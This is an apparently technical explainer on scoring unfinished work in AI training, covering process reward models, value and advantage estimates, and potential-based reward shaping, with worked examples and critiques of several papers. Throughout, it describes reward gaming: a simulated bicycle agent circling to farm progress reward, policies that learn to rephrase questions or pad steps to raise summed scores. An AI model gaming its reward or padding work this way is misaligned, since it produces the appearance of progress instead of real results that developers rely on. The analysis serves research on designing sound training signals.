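# Feedback on unfinished work in AI training: how reliable it is and when it misleads

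## What an overseer scores when the work is unfinished

AI developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an overseer scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The overseer can be a person, a language model instructed to judge, or a reward model, which is a model trained to score outputs in place of a person or an automatic checker. Usually the overseer scores a finished answer, but developers also use scores for unfinished work, such as one line of a proof, half a draft, or the first actions of an agent (a system that works through a task by using tools). How accurately an overseer can judge unfinished work is a separate question from what a model learns from training on those judgements.

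### A problem in four steps

Suppose a model has to add 99 fractions, 1/(1×2) + 1/(2×3) + … + 1/(99×100), and writes this:

1. The general term is 1/(n(n+1)), with n running from 1 to 99.
2. That equals 1/n + 1/(n+1).
3. Check with n = 1: the left side is 1/2 and the right side is 3/2, so the plus must be a minus.
4. In the sum of 1/n − 1/(n+1), everything cancels except 1 − 1/100, so the answer is 99/100.

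The answer is right, although step two is false as written. The *partial state* at any point is the task plus everything the model has produced so far. For text, researchers also call it a prefix. The *policy* is the system in training, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next step in each partial state. The *return* is the total reward over a whole attempt. If a checker gives a reward of 1 for the answer 99/100 and 0 for anything else, this attempt has a return of 1.

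Under *outcome supervision*, the overseer gives feedback only on the finished work, so the model gets its 1 and the false line is rewarded along with the others. Under *process supervision*, the overseer gives feedback on intermediate steps, so each of the four lines gets its own score. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) distinguishes the two by the data they produce. Outcome data record only the sum of the rewards over an attempt, while process data record the reward at every step. A reward model that scores each step of a solution is called a process reward model, or PRM.

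### Why developers want feedback before the end

Final results provide little feedback for the amount of text they cover. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey by Zhang (2026), reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 writes about 23,000 tokens (word fragments) on an average problem from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and gets a single verdict of right or wrong. An agent's run typically lasts from 10 to more than 100 turns and often totals 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. The verdict also comes late and doesn't show which step mattered. The simplest training methods apply it equally to every step, so in a failed run a wrong tool call on turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of sound actions that follow it.

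Getting a final result can also take a lot of compute or time. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents 58,000 times on real software bugs and processed 36 billion tokens, or roughly 620,000 for every pass or fail. Automatic tests marked those runs, but a long proof can take an expert days to check, and a business plan may need years to succeed or fail.

Language models can also reach correct answers by incorrect reasoning, which a check on the answer alone misses. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) give this as the original reason for process reward models (PRMs) in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. Process supervision could show more precisely which steps went wrong, but Jia and colleagues point out that labeling the steps takes substantial human effort.

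### Three things a score on step two can mean

An overseer who scores step two may be judging its *local correctness*, meaning whether the step is valid given what came before. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding context. The plus sign makes step two erroneous by that standard. After an error, it is unclear what it would mean for later steps to be correct, because they build on it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* therefore labels whole prefixes, and once a prefix contains an error, every longer one counts as erroneous too. The solution above thus keeps its error label to the end, even though step three repairs the mistake.

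The overseer may instead be estimating *value*, the return to expect from a partial state if a given policy carries on. With a right-or-wrong ending, that is simply the chance of success. Write s for the partial state, π for the policy that continues, G for the return and 𝔼 for an average over all the ways the attempt might go:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G \mid s, \pi\,\right]$$

The *Q-value* is the return to expect after taking a particular step a and then following the policy:

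$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G \mid s, a, \pi\,\right]$$

When a model only writes text, each step leads to exactly one new partial state, so the step's Q-value equals the value of that state. For an agent, the two can differ because a website or tool may respond in more than one way.

Or the score may stand for *advantage*, which is how much the step changed the prospects:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

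Some invented numbers show how far these can come apart. Say that after step one the model has a 0.5 chance of reaching the right answer, and that it then writes one of two second steps with equal probability. One is the false split with the plus sign. It exposes the right method, the model usually catches the sign later, and the chance of success rises to 0.7. The other puts all 99 fractions over the common denominator 100!, which is perfectly valid and leads into arithmetic with 158-digit numbers. The chance drops to 0.3. (The average of 0.7 and 0.3 is 0.5, as it has to be: the value of a state is the average of the Q-values of the steps the policy might take there.)

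Another attempt starts by converting the fractions to rounded decimals, after which its chance of success is only 0.1. Its second step adds the first two fractions exactly and gets 2/3, which hints at the pattern and raises the chance to 0.3.

| Second step | Valid? | Chance before | Chance after (Q-value) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common denominator 100! | Yes | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Split with the wrong sign | No | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
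| Exact sum of two fractions, after a poor start | Yes | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.2 |

Three overseers can score these steps differently without any of them making a mistake. One who marks correctness passes the two valid steps (the exact sum and the common denominator) and fails the split. One who scores value ranks the split highest and the two valid steps equal. One who scores advantage gives the split and the exact sum the same mark, and gives only the common denominator a negative mark.

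The choice affects which partial solutions a search keeps. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes a search that can keep only a limited number at a time. If the search ranks them by Q-value, it keeps a step that lowered the chance of success by 0.05, because that step started from a strong position, and discards one that raised the chance by 0.20 from a weaker position. The paper also objects to scoring steps on correctness, because a model may need to write repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach an answer. This is a good objection when only the final answer matters, but a much weaker one when someone will rely on the reasoning.

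*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers use "process reward model" (PRM) both for models that judge whether a step is correct and for models that estimate the chance of eventual success. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tries to keep the two apart by using "PRM" for a model that judges whether the reasoning steps are sound and "value function" for one that estimates how much reward remains from the current point.

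Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *DuaShepherd*, showed that the distinction matters for real reward models by training two from the same base model, one on human labels of step correctness and one on estimates of eventual success. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the earliest wrong step in a solution, the correctness model had an average F1 score (a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms) of 57.5, against 25.3 for the other. Part of that gap may come from applying a fixed cut-off of 0.5 to both, which is an odd way to identify errors from a chance of success. The two were often close at picking the best of 64 finished solutions. They tied at 47.2% correct on solutions from one model and scored 80.8% and 82.0% on those from another, though the correctness model led by five points on a third. Multiplying the two models' scores gave an average F1 of 63.0 on ProcessBench, better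 than either alone, which suggests that each carries information the other lacks.

### Estimating the chance of success

Researchers can't read the value of a partial state directly from its text, so they estimate it with *rollouts*, which are completions sampled from that state. If K of N rollouts reach the right answer, the estimate is K/N. One rollout is not enough for a reliable estimate. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) sampled new continuations from the last sound point before a failure. Some reached the correct answer, which showed that in those cases the original failure had come from the path the model happened to take.

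Even a batch of rollouts gives only a rough estimate of the success rate. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* that a second batch from the same prefix could give a different K. Their dataset has 16 rollouts per prefix, so an estimate of a true success rate of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.125. Advantage is even harder to estimate because it is the difference between two noisy estimates. For the common-denominator step, the true drop is 0.2 and the standard error is about 0.17, nearly as large as the drop.

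Some datasets use a cruder label, marking a step as good if any rollout from it succeeds. Pan and colleagues call this the hard estimate. With 16 rollouts, the common-denominator step would be labeled good 99.7% of the time.

Rollouts also make poor labels for correctness. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes incorrect steps that get a good label because the model later corrects itself, and correct steps that get a bad one because the model later makes a mistake. These labels are wrong only if they are supposed to measure correctness, and they may be quite accurate as estimates of value. Sampling rollouts also takes a lot of compute, so many training methods use a value network, a model trained alongside the policy to predict the value of partial states, which has errors of its own.

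### The same draft in different hands

The π in each formula matters because value depends on which model finishes the work. A weaker model that never rechecks earlier lines would carry the plus sign from the false split to the end and almost always fail, so the split is a bad step for that model. A much stronger model would succeed from either the split or the common denominator, so both advantages would be close to zero.

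Ganz and colleagues measured something close to this with coding agents, on tasks where one model handed its half-done work to another. Anthropic's cheaper model, Haiku 4.5, solved 60.7% of the tasks alone. When the stronger Opus 4.7 took over from Haiku partway, it solved 69.2%. Haiku's half-done work was therefore worth about 0.61 or 0.69, depending on which model finished it. Opus alone solved 79.2%, so starting from Haiku's work lowered its success rate on average. On a somewhat different set of tasks, Haiku solved 65.6% when it took over from Opus, compared with 54.6% for Haiku alone and 75.8% for Opus alone.

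The finisher's success also depends on what it inherits. With two OpenAI models, the stronger one solved 67.5% of tasks when it received the weaker model's edited files and the full record of how they were produced, and 79.7% when it received only the files. A partial state includes the weaker model's false trails, which can make the finisher do worse.

Unfinished reasoning can also be of little use to a model that must answer at once but quite useful to one that can continue it. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning texts into ten parts and showed weaker models increasingly long prefixes. On AIME problems, when these models had to answer at once, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only once the text already contained the answer. When they could keep reasoning, 88% came before that point.

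A PRM typically has no information about which model will finish the work. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, define the chance of success relative to a particular language model and observe that a PRM's inputs do not identify that model. They found that PRMs tend to overestimate the chance of success, most of all for weaker models and harder problems. Some of this error is unavoidable, because one score cannot be right for two models with different chances of success.

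### Accurate scores and useful training

Researchers check whether a judgement is accurate by comparing it with a reference for what it is meant to measure, such as expert labels for correctness or the results of many rollouts for value. They have to train a model on the judgement and examine the finished work to see how it affects training. A judgement that does well on one of these tests may not do well on the other.

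Setlur and colleagues show that accurate scores can have a bad effect. A strong model can solve a problem from nearly any starting point, even one that only restates the question, so a high Q-value for the restatement is correct. But when they rewarded each step of a policy in training according to a strong model's Q-values, the policy learned to rephrase the question repeatedly and did not solve it.

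Partial credit can go wrong in a similar way. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) considers outputs that must satisfy two constraints and compares giving a reward of 0.5 for each one met with rewarding only outputs that meet both. Although 0.5 is a fair score for half-right work, partial credit can teach the policy only the easier constraint if it starts out much better at that one than at the other. When the two are about equally hard at the start, both schemes tend to work.

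Inaccurate scores can also be harmless, depending on how they are used. Park and colleagues note that if a PRM overestimates every draft's chance of success but keeps the drafts in the same order, it still picks the same one. The overestimates do harm when the score decides how many attempts to make. By the paper's formula, a 95% chance of at least one success takes nine attempts if each succeeds with probability 0.3, but if the PRM's estimate is 0.7, the system stops after three and succeeds only about 66% of the time. In training, a way of adding intermediate rewards called potential-based shaping tolerates even badly wrong state scores. It rewards only the change in a state score, so the intermediate rewards cancel over an attempt. *ProCredit* (2026) applies this to agents. It rewards a turn that advances the task, subtracts the same amount for a turn that undoes progress, and gives nothing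 for a turn that only looks something up.

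## Theory: intermediate rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Potential-based shaping grew out of a practical problem with rewarding progress. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and added a small reward for riding towards it. There was no penalty for riding away, so the agent learned to circle near the start, collecting the reward on the part of each lap that took it towards the goal. A loop like this, which returns to its starting point with a net gain in reward, is a *positive reward cycle*. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified which extra rewards can never create such a cycle or otherwise change the best policy.

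### Rewarding progress without rewarding delay

Suppose an agent stands three steps from a goal, has 20 steps to get there, and earns 5 for arriving. To guide it, a designer adds 1 for each step nearer and nothing for each step away. Going straight to the goal earns 3 + 5 = 8. An agent that paces back and forth and arrives at step 19 takes 11 steps nearer and 8 steps away, so it earns 11 + 5 = 16. Even an agent that paces until time runs out can earn 11 without arriving.

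The remedy is to penalize steps away from the goal. Each state gets a score, called its *potential* and written Φ, and the intermediate reward for each step is the change in Φ. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal, a step nearer adds 1 and a step away subtracts 1. The dawdling agent now gets 11 − 8 = 3 for its movements, the same as the direct one, and both end with a total of 8.

The general form has a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay (γ = 1 means no discounting). For a move from state s to state s′, the extra reward is

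$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With no discounting and no time penalty, going straight and dawdling both earn 5 in the original task. With γ = 0.9, going straight earns 7.05 and dawdling earns 3.75. The γ in F has to match the one in the task. If the agent discounts at 0.9 but the designer rewards the undiscounted change in Φ, a step closer to the goal followed by a step back earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the agent can again gain reward by looping.

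### Why the terms cancel

Take an attempt that passes through states s₀, s₁, and so on up to s_T. Its extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The agent gains γᵗΦ(s_t) on entering each state between the first and last and loses the same amount on leaving it, so only the terms for the first and last states remain in the total. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, including which one is best.

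The argument also works from any state partway through an attempt. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from both the value of state s and the Q-value of every step taken from it, so every advantage is unchanged. If attempts never end, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows, as long as Φ is bounded and γ is below 1.

The proof does not require Φ to be a sensible measure of progress. The table gives undiscounted totals for the example, including those for a potential with the wrong sign. Both potentials drop to zero when time runs out.

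| Attempt | +1 nearer, 0 away | Φ = minus distance | Φ = plus distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Dawdles, arrives at step 19 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Paces until time runs out | 11 | 3 | −3 |

Giving Φ the wrong sign lowers every total reward by 6, so reaching the goal still scores 5 more than not reaching it, as in the original task. But each step towards the goal now brings an immediate penalty of 1, while an agent that moves away gains 1 per step and loses it all only at the end. A badly wrong Φ can therefore slow learning a great deal, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

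Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, rely on this tolerance to train simulated robots. They use a small, cheap vision-language model (a model that takes both images and text) to compare pairs of images and pick the one closer to the goal, then train Φ on its choices. Errors in these choices could teach the robot the wrong task if the choices were used directly as the reward. Because the choices are used to train a potential instead, they argue, errors only reduce how much faster the robot learns.

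### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any extra reward that is not potential-based changes the best policy in some task. Potential-based shaping is therefore the only kind that is certain to be safe when a designer knows nothing about a task's rewards or how actions change its state.

Extra rewards that are not potential-based can still be harmless in a particular task. In the example, raising the arrival reward from 5 to 6 is not potential-based, because the extra 1 goes only to agents that arrive, but arriving remains the best plan. If the world had a second exit worth 5.5, the same change would send the agent to a different exit. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that every non-trivial environment has safe extra rewards that no potential can express. A designer may not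 know enough about the task to find them.

### Endings must have a potential of zero

Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that the guarantee for tasks that end depends on giving terminal states zero potential. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this includes the state where training cuts off an attempt after a fixed number of steps. For a language model, that would be where it hits the length limit.

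The wrong-sign potential shows what happens otherwise. An agent that walks away from the goal for all 20 steps ends 23 steps from it. If the potential stays at 23, the agent earns a total of 20, far more than the 2 for reaching the goal. If the potential drops to zero at the cut-off, the last step's reward is −22 and the total is −3, the same as for any other failed attempt.

This condition is easy to miss, even in a test of the theorem. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, use a language model's progress scores as the potential and conclude that the scores can be arbitrarily wrong without changing the best policy. In their test on a task with three states, the best policy stayed the same under all four potentials they tried, including one up to 20 times as large as the task's reward.

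However, their proof covers attempts that go on indefinitely, where the leftover term vanishes, and the test task takes only two steps. With Φ equal to 1 everywhere, the best policy's reported return falls from 0.90 to 0.71. Subtracting Φ(s₀) alone would give −0.10. The other 0.81 is the leftover term, γ²Φ at the goal, so the goal's potential was not zero. The best policy remained best in these four cases, but a potential of −3 at the goal would have made it better never to finish. Their framework produces only positive scores, so a more likely problem is that the language model gives a high score to a failed ending.

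### Potentials that change during training

A learned potential usually improves during training, and two sources seem to disagree about whether the guarantee still holds when it does. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee holds for a potential that changes over time. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, write that the standard guarantee needs a fixed potential and no longer applies directly if the potential is updated alongside the policy. They train a model to predict how much text remains to be written, and propose using its prediction as a potential, set to zero at the end of the text. They leave reinforcement learning with this potential to future work, and recommend freezing the potential before it begins.

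Both are right about the theorem they have in mind. In the 1999 version, Φ depends only on the state. Devlin and Kudenko add a time to each term:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t)$$

The terms still cancel if the score added when an agent enters a state is the same as the score subtracted when it leaves. Suppose an agent gains 0.6 on entering a state, the scoring model then updates the state's score to 0.2, and the agent loses only 0.2 on leaving. It keeps the difference of 0.4 without having achieved anything.

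Language-model training can easily avoid this. If one frozen copy of the scoring model scores every attempt in a batch and is updated only between batches, the terms cancel exactly within each attempt. They may not cancel if the model is updated in the middle of an attempt or if old and new scores are mixed. Müller and Kudenko's 2026 method keeps improving its potential throughout training and reuses stored experience, so it recomputes the stored shaping rewards after every update. Freezing the potential still has a practical advantage, because the target for a value network trained on shaped rewards changes whenever Φ does.

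The same mismatch can arise without any update to the model. In the framework of Hounwanou and colleagues, a planner gives the agent a series of subgoals, and Φ measures progress on the current one. When the agent completes a subgoal, the reward adds the new state's score for the old subgoal, but the next step subtracts that state's score for the new subgoal. If those scores are 1.0 and 0.1, the agent keeps 0.9 (before discounting). The agent's actions determine when the switch happens, so this difference is no longer a constant, and the agent could collect it again if the planner reissued the subgoal. The terms would cancel again if the new state were scored against the new subgoal as soon as the agent reached it.

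### Converting advice into a potential

People often have advice, such as "reward the agent for braking here", that is not in the form of a state score. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan et al., 2015) proposed a way to turn any such reward into a potential that depends on the state, the action and the time. *Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping* (Behboudian et al., 2022) showed that this conversion can still change the best policy.

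Potentials that depend on the action are risky because they shift the Q-values of actions in the same state by different amounts. Suppose two actions have Q-values of 1.0 and 0.9 and potentials of 0.5 and 0.1. Their shaped Q-values are 0.5 and 0.8, so the agent picks the worse action unless it adds the potentials back before choosing. Behboudian and colleagues instead propose using the advice unchanged and steadily reducing its weight to zero before training ends, so that the last part of training uses the task's own reward.

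### When the shaping adds up to a bonus on the final answer

Many recent methods for training language models use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. It applies the result to every token in the attempt, so only the attempt's total reward matters. If a shaping term obeys the rule on endings, its total is −Φ(s₀) for every attempt in the group, and subtracting the average removes it. Under plain GRPO, shaping therefore affects training only if it breaks one of the conditions that guarantee the best policy stays the same.

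*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) keeps the guarantee that the best policy is unchanged. Its proof correctly shows that, with the potential set to zero at the end of the text, the diversity reward adds the same constant to every attempt's total. The total therefore carries no information about diversity, and the shaping could influence training only if the training method gives different steps different credit.

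Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, claim the guarantee for a bonus that does affect training. They train a reward model to judge reasoning quality, using only solutions with correct answers. An attempt with a wrong answer earns 0, and one with a correct answer earns 0.8 plus 0.2 times a quality score between 0 and 1. To show that this leaves the set of best policies unchanged, they treat the quality score as a potential and add up its changes over the attempt. The sum equals the complete response's score, which they use as the bonus. But that sum is the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T), which must be zero for the guarantee to hold.

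Their proof uses the Bellman equation, which expresses the best Q-value of a step in terms of the best Q-values one step later. They subtract the potential from every Q-value and show that the result satisfies the equation for the shaped task. This works at every step except the last. Once an attempt is over, no reward remains, so the value must be zero, but the subtraction makes it minus the potential, which here is the weighted quality score.

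The claim is therefore false as stated. Two solutions with the right answer earn the same original reward, but the bonus favours the one with the higher quality score. A weaker claim holds because only correct answers receive the bonus. Any correct answer earns at least 0.8 and any wrong one earns nothing, so a policy that could freely choose its response to every question would still always choose a correct one.

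A real model cannot choose that freely, and may have to trade accuracy for quality. Suppose one policy is right 90% of the time with an average quality score of 0.2 on its correct answers, and another is right 80% of the time with an average of 0.9. Their average rewards are 0.756 and 0.784, so training would favour the less accurate one. The bonus may still be useful. In experiments by Zhang, Li and colleagues, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 46.0% on mathematics tests after training with the bonus and 44.0% without it. This is evidence, independent of the theorem, that the quality score is a helpful second objective.

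Several papers make a similar argument for diversity bonuses:

- *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) rewards an image generator for the change in diversity at each step of removing noise, which adds up to the diversity of the finished image. The paper claims that the best policy is unchanged, but it also warns that the model may exploit the bonus at the expense of the main objective, and limits the bonus for that reason. The warning fits a bonus that changes which policy earns the most.
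- *Many Ways to Succeed* (2026) gives robot policies a diversity bonus on whole attempts, restricted to successful ones. The restriction stops the robot from earning a bonus for unusual failures. It also makes a state's potential depend on how the attempt later turns out, which the state alone does not determine.
- *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) states the theorem for language models, with the difference in diversity applied to every pair of neighbouring states and no exception for the last.

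### Shaping for agents, and what normalisation does to it

Training methods for agents often give each action its own credit, so shaping can have an effect without a bonus on the ending. *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses shaping to find the useful actions in failed attempts. In one simulated household task, an agent had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. In one failed attempt, the agent opened the cabinet but later went wrong. In another, from the same spot, it issued a useless command to go to the cabinet. The two actions get similar blame when judged by final results.

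PGPO estimates the potential of a state as the average return of the attempts in the group that reached it, and scores each action by how much it raises the potential. If successful attempts often passed through the state with the cabinet open, opening it gets credit even in an attempt that failed. The method standardises these scores among actions taken from the same state and adds them to the usual advantage, with the most weight on tasks where few attempts succeed.

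Zheng and colleagues say that this training signal lacks the invariance of potential-based shaping. Standardising divides the changes in Φ by a different number in each state, so the reward for entering a state no longer matches the penalty for leaving it. Even without this rescaling, PGPO would differ from ordinary shaping because it credits each action only with its own change in potential. Ordinary shaping includes all the later changes in an action's return, so an agent that enters an overrated state eventually loses the credit. In PGPO, an error in the estimated potential can push the policy in the wrong direction, and nothing later in the attempt corrects it.

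*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a potential difference to a single decision, whether to use a tool. Its agent answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. The training system asks for the agent's answer just before the tool call and again after the agent has reasoned about the result. It scores each answer 1 if correct and −1 if wrong, and the value of the call is the second score minus the first. A call that turns a wrong answer into a right one earns 2, and one that leaves the score unchanged earns 0.

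They describe the theorem as an argument that this form of reward is sound, but not as an end-to-end guarantee, because they normalise the differences within groups and apply them to whole attempts. The implementation departs from the theorem in other ways. It switches off this reward when the difference is negative and leaves the penalty to the reward for the final answer. It also keeps the second answer's score in the total instead of dropping it to zero at the end. The first answer is not a fixed starting point either, because it comes after reasoning that the agent controls. An agent that first settles on a wrong answer and corrects it after the tool call therefore earns a larger difference than one that was right all along.

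Even so, rewarding the difference between the two scores helped in practice. Feng and colleagues compared it with rewarding their sum. An agent can raise the sum by writing its answer early, but this raises both scores equally and so leaves the difference unchanged. The version that used the sum improved fastest at first, then stalled and finished below ordinary GRPO on training accuracy. On five tests it averaged 67.5%, against 72.0% for the full method.

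### Speed, exploration and finite training

The theorem compares policies by the returns they would earn and doesn't cover how quickly an agent will find a good one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists learning 5 to 50 times faster among the guarantees, but the proof doesn't establish any speed-up.

Even an ideal potential may not help. If Φ is the true value of each state under the best policy, every optimal action gets a shaped reward of zero and every other action gets less, which should make good actions easy to recognise. Müller and Kudenko tested this potential in 2025 on a 25-by-25 grid, where an agent had to travel between opposite corners. With initial Q-value estimates of 1 or −1, the agent had still not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. If the initial estimates are too high, the agent has to try every action before it can rule any out, and if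 they are too low, it can fix on the first poor action it tries. Starting at zero worked quickly but took a long time to become stable, and moving the starting value by 0.01 solved that.

Shaping that preserves the best policy can also weaken exploration, because it later takes away the reward the agent earned for exploring. Forbes and colleagues studied this in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which an agent gets almost no reward until it has explored widely. A bonus for reaching unfamiliar states can change the best policy, so they tried three ways of preventing that, but none performed better than the original bonus. The first subtracts the whole bonus at the end of the game, the second subtracts each bonus after a delay, and the third fades the bonus out over training.

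They then designed a method that adjusts the bonus only when it would make a worse action look better than the best one, or the reverse. This method does not require the bonus to cancel, and it outperformed the plain bonus. However, it needs the true values of actions to determine when to adjust the bonus. In practice it takes these from learned value networks, so the theoretical guarantee gives less protection when those networks are wrong.

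A reward with the right best policy also doesn't help if training ends before the agent finds that policy. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained agents in a small grid world to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. With only the task's own reward, the agents succeeded 2.3% of the time after 3,000 training attempts. The researchers then had a language model write bonuses for intermediate achievements and revise them after short trial runs. The success rate rose to 97.6%, with up to 50% more training attempts in total.

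These bonuses are not potential-based, and Wang and colleagues say there is no guarantee that the bonuses leave the best policy unchanged. A one-time bonus for a milestone can change which route the agent prefers, and a bonus given at every step can make longer attempts earn more reward. In this task the bonuses were worth the risk, because the reward that was certain to have the right best policy had produced agents that almost never reached the goal.

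## Theory: which step scores are safe to maximise, and whether they are needed

Many training methods have a reward model score each step and train the policy to maximise the total of those scores, instead of shaping the task's own reward. Whether this produces good finished work depends on what the scores measure. Jia and colleagues proved that maximising total advantage gives the best policy for the task, while maximising the total of Q-values may not. They also gave conditions under which a developer does not need step feedback.

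### Advantages add up to the right total

Choose any fixed policy μ as the finisher, and score each step by its advantage under μ. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π from the start of the task. A standard result, the performance difference lemma, gives the total advantage that π collects on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} A^{\mu}(s_t,a_t)\right]=J(\pi)-J(\mu)$$

J(μ) does not depend on π, so the policy that collects the most advantage also has the highest return. The finisher can be much weaker than the policy being trained.

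The lemma is a relative of the shaping theorem. If each step leads to exactly one new state and there is no discounting, the Q-value of a step is the task's own reward r for that step plus the value of the next state s′. Subtracting the value of the current state gives

$$A^{\mu}(s,a)=r(s,a)+V^{\mu}(s')-V^{\mu}(s)$$

This is the true reward plus a potential difference, where the potential is the finisher's value. That value is zero once an attempt is over, as the rule on endings requires, so the advantages in any attempt add up to its return minus the value of the starting state. Under plain GRPO, which uses only each attempt's total reward, replacing the final-answer reward with the sum of exact advantages would change nothing.

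In practice a reward model has to estimate the advantages. Suppose its root-mean-square error is ε, and training finds a policy π̂ whose total predicted score is within ε_alg of the highest possible. Jia and colleagues bound the loss compared with the best policy π*:

$$J(\pi^{*})-J(\hat\pi)\le 2H\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon+\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$$

H is the number of steps. C is the highest ratio, for any policy, of how often it could reach a state and take a particular step there to how often that state and step appear together in the data used to measure the error. The paper defines ε as a limit on the mean squared error, but its proof requires a limit on the root-mean-square error. With 10 steps, C = 4 and an error of 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 0.4 when the highest possible return is 1. That is a worst case, but it shows that the guarantee is weak unless the error is very small.

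Shaping tolerates far more error, even though the formula is the same, because it keeps the real final result and errors in the state scores cancel over an attempt. If a reward model predicts each step's advantage directly and its predictions replace the real result, the errors need not cancel. For example, if the model overrates one kind of idle step by 0.01, a policy that takes that step 100 times gains an extra point.

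### Q-values count the same prospects repeatedly

A step's Q-value is the chance of success after that step. It includes the chance the attempt already had before the step, so adding up Q-values counts that earlier chance again at every step. Suppose one attempt opens with a step that raises the chance of solving a problem from 0.5 to 0.6, then adds five steps of padding that leave it at 0.6. Its Q-values sum to 3.6. Another attempt solves the problem in two steps, so its Q-values sum to at most 2, and the padded attempt scores higher.

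| Attempt | Q-values | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six steps, mostly padding | 0.6 each | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| Two steps, correct answer | 0.9, 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.5 |

Training on the sum of Q-values favours the padded attempt by almost two to one. If that attempt stops there without an answer, its sixth Q-value is 0, and its totals become 3.0 and −0.5.

Averaging the Q-values would rank these two attempts correctly, but it would not help in the example that Jia and colleagues use for their proof, where every attempt has two steps. The agent first picks one of two branches. The second action then earns either 1 or 0 in the first branch, and either 2/3 or 1/2 in the second. The finisher always takes the worse second action, so the Q-value of entering the first branch is 0 and that of entering the second is 1/2.

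| Route, with the better second action | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First branch | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Second branch | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A policy that maximises Q-values takes the second branch and loses 1/3 of the available reward. Every Q-value in the table is exact for that finisher, so a more accurate reward model would not fix the problem.

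Q-values cause trouble when a method adds them across steps or uses them to compare steps taken from different states. If a method credits each step only with its own score and compares it with alternatives from the same state, Q-values and advantages lead to the same choice, because they differ by the same amount for every alternative. Setlur and colleagues make this point about an idealised update that covers every possible step.

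Adding up marks for correct steps is also risky, because a 100-step proof with two false steps gets 98 marks while a sound 10-step proof gets 10. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, calculates that a model whose steps are each 99% likely to be right averages 99 correct steps out of 100 but has only a 37% chance of getting all 100 right. Rewarding only fully correct work fixes the objective but makes it hard to learn. For a model that is right 95% of the time per step, the gradient (the direction and size of the training adjustment) is about 0.6% as large as with the additive reward. Emadi proposes starting with the sum and shifting weight to the all-correct reward as the model improves.

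### Choosing the finisher

If training uses the total of exact advantages, the choice of finisher has no effect on which policy is best. Setlur and colleagues found that the choice matters a great deal in their method, because it credits each step with only that step's advantage and leaves out the later ones. They call the finisher the *prover*. The effective score for a step combines its Q-value under the policy in training, π, with its advantage under the prover, μ:

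$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\alpha A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

The first term comes from final answers, and α sets the weight of the second. If the policy serves as its own prover, the second term only multiplies the average update by 1 + α, without changing its direction. A policy that almost never succeeds also has advantages close to zero at nearly every step.

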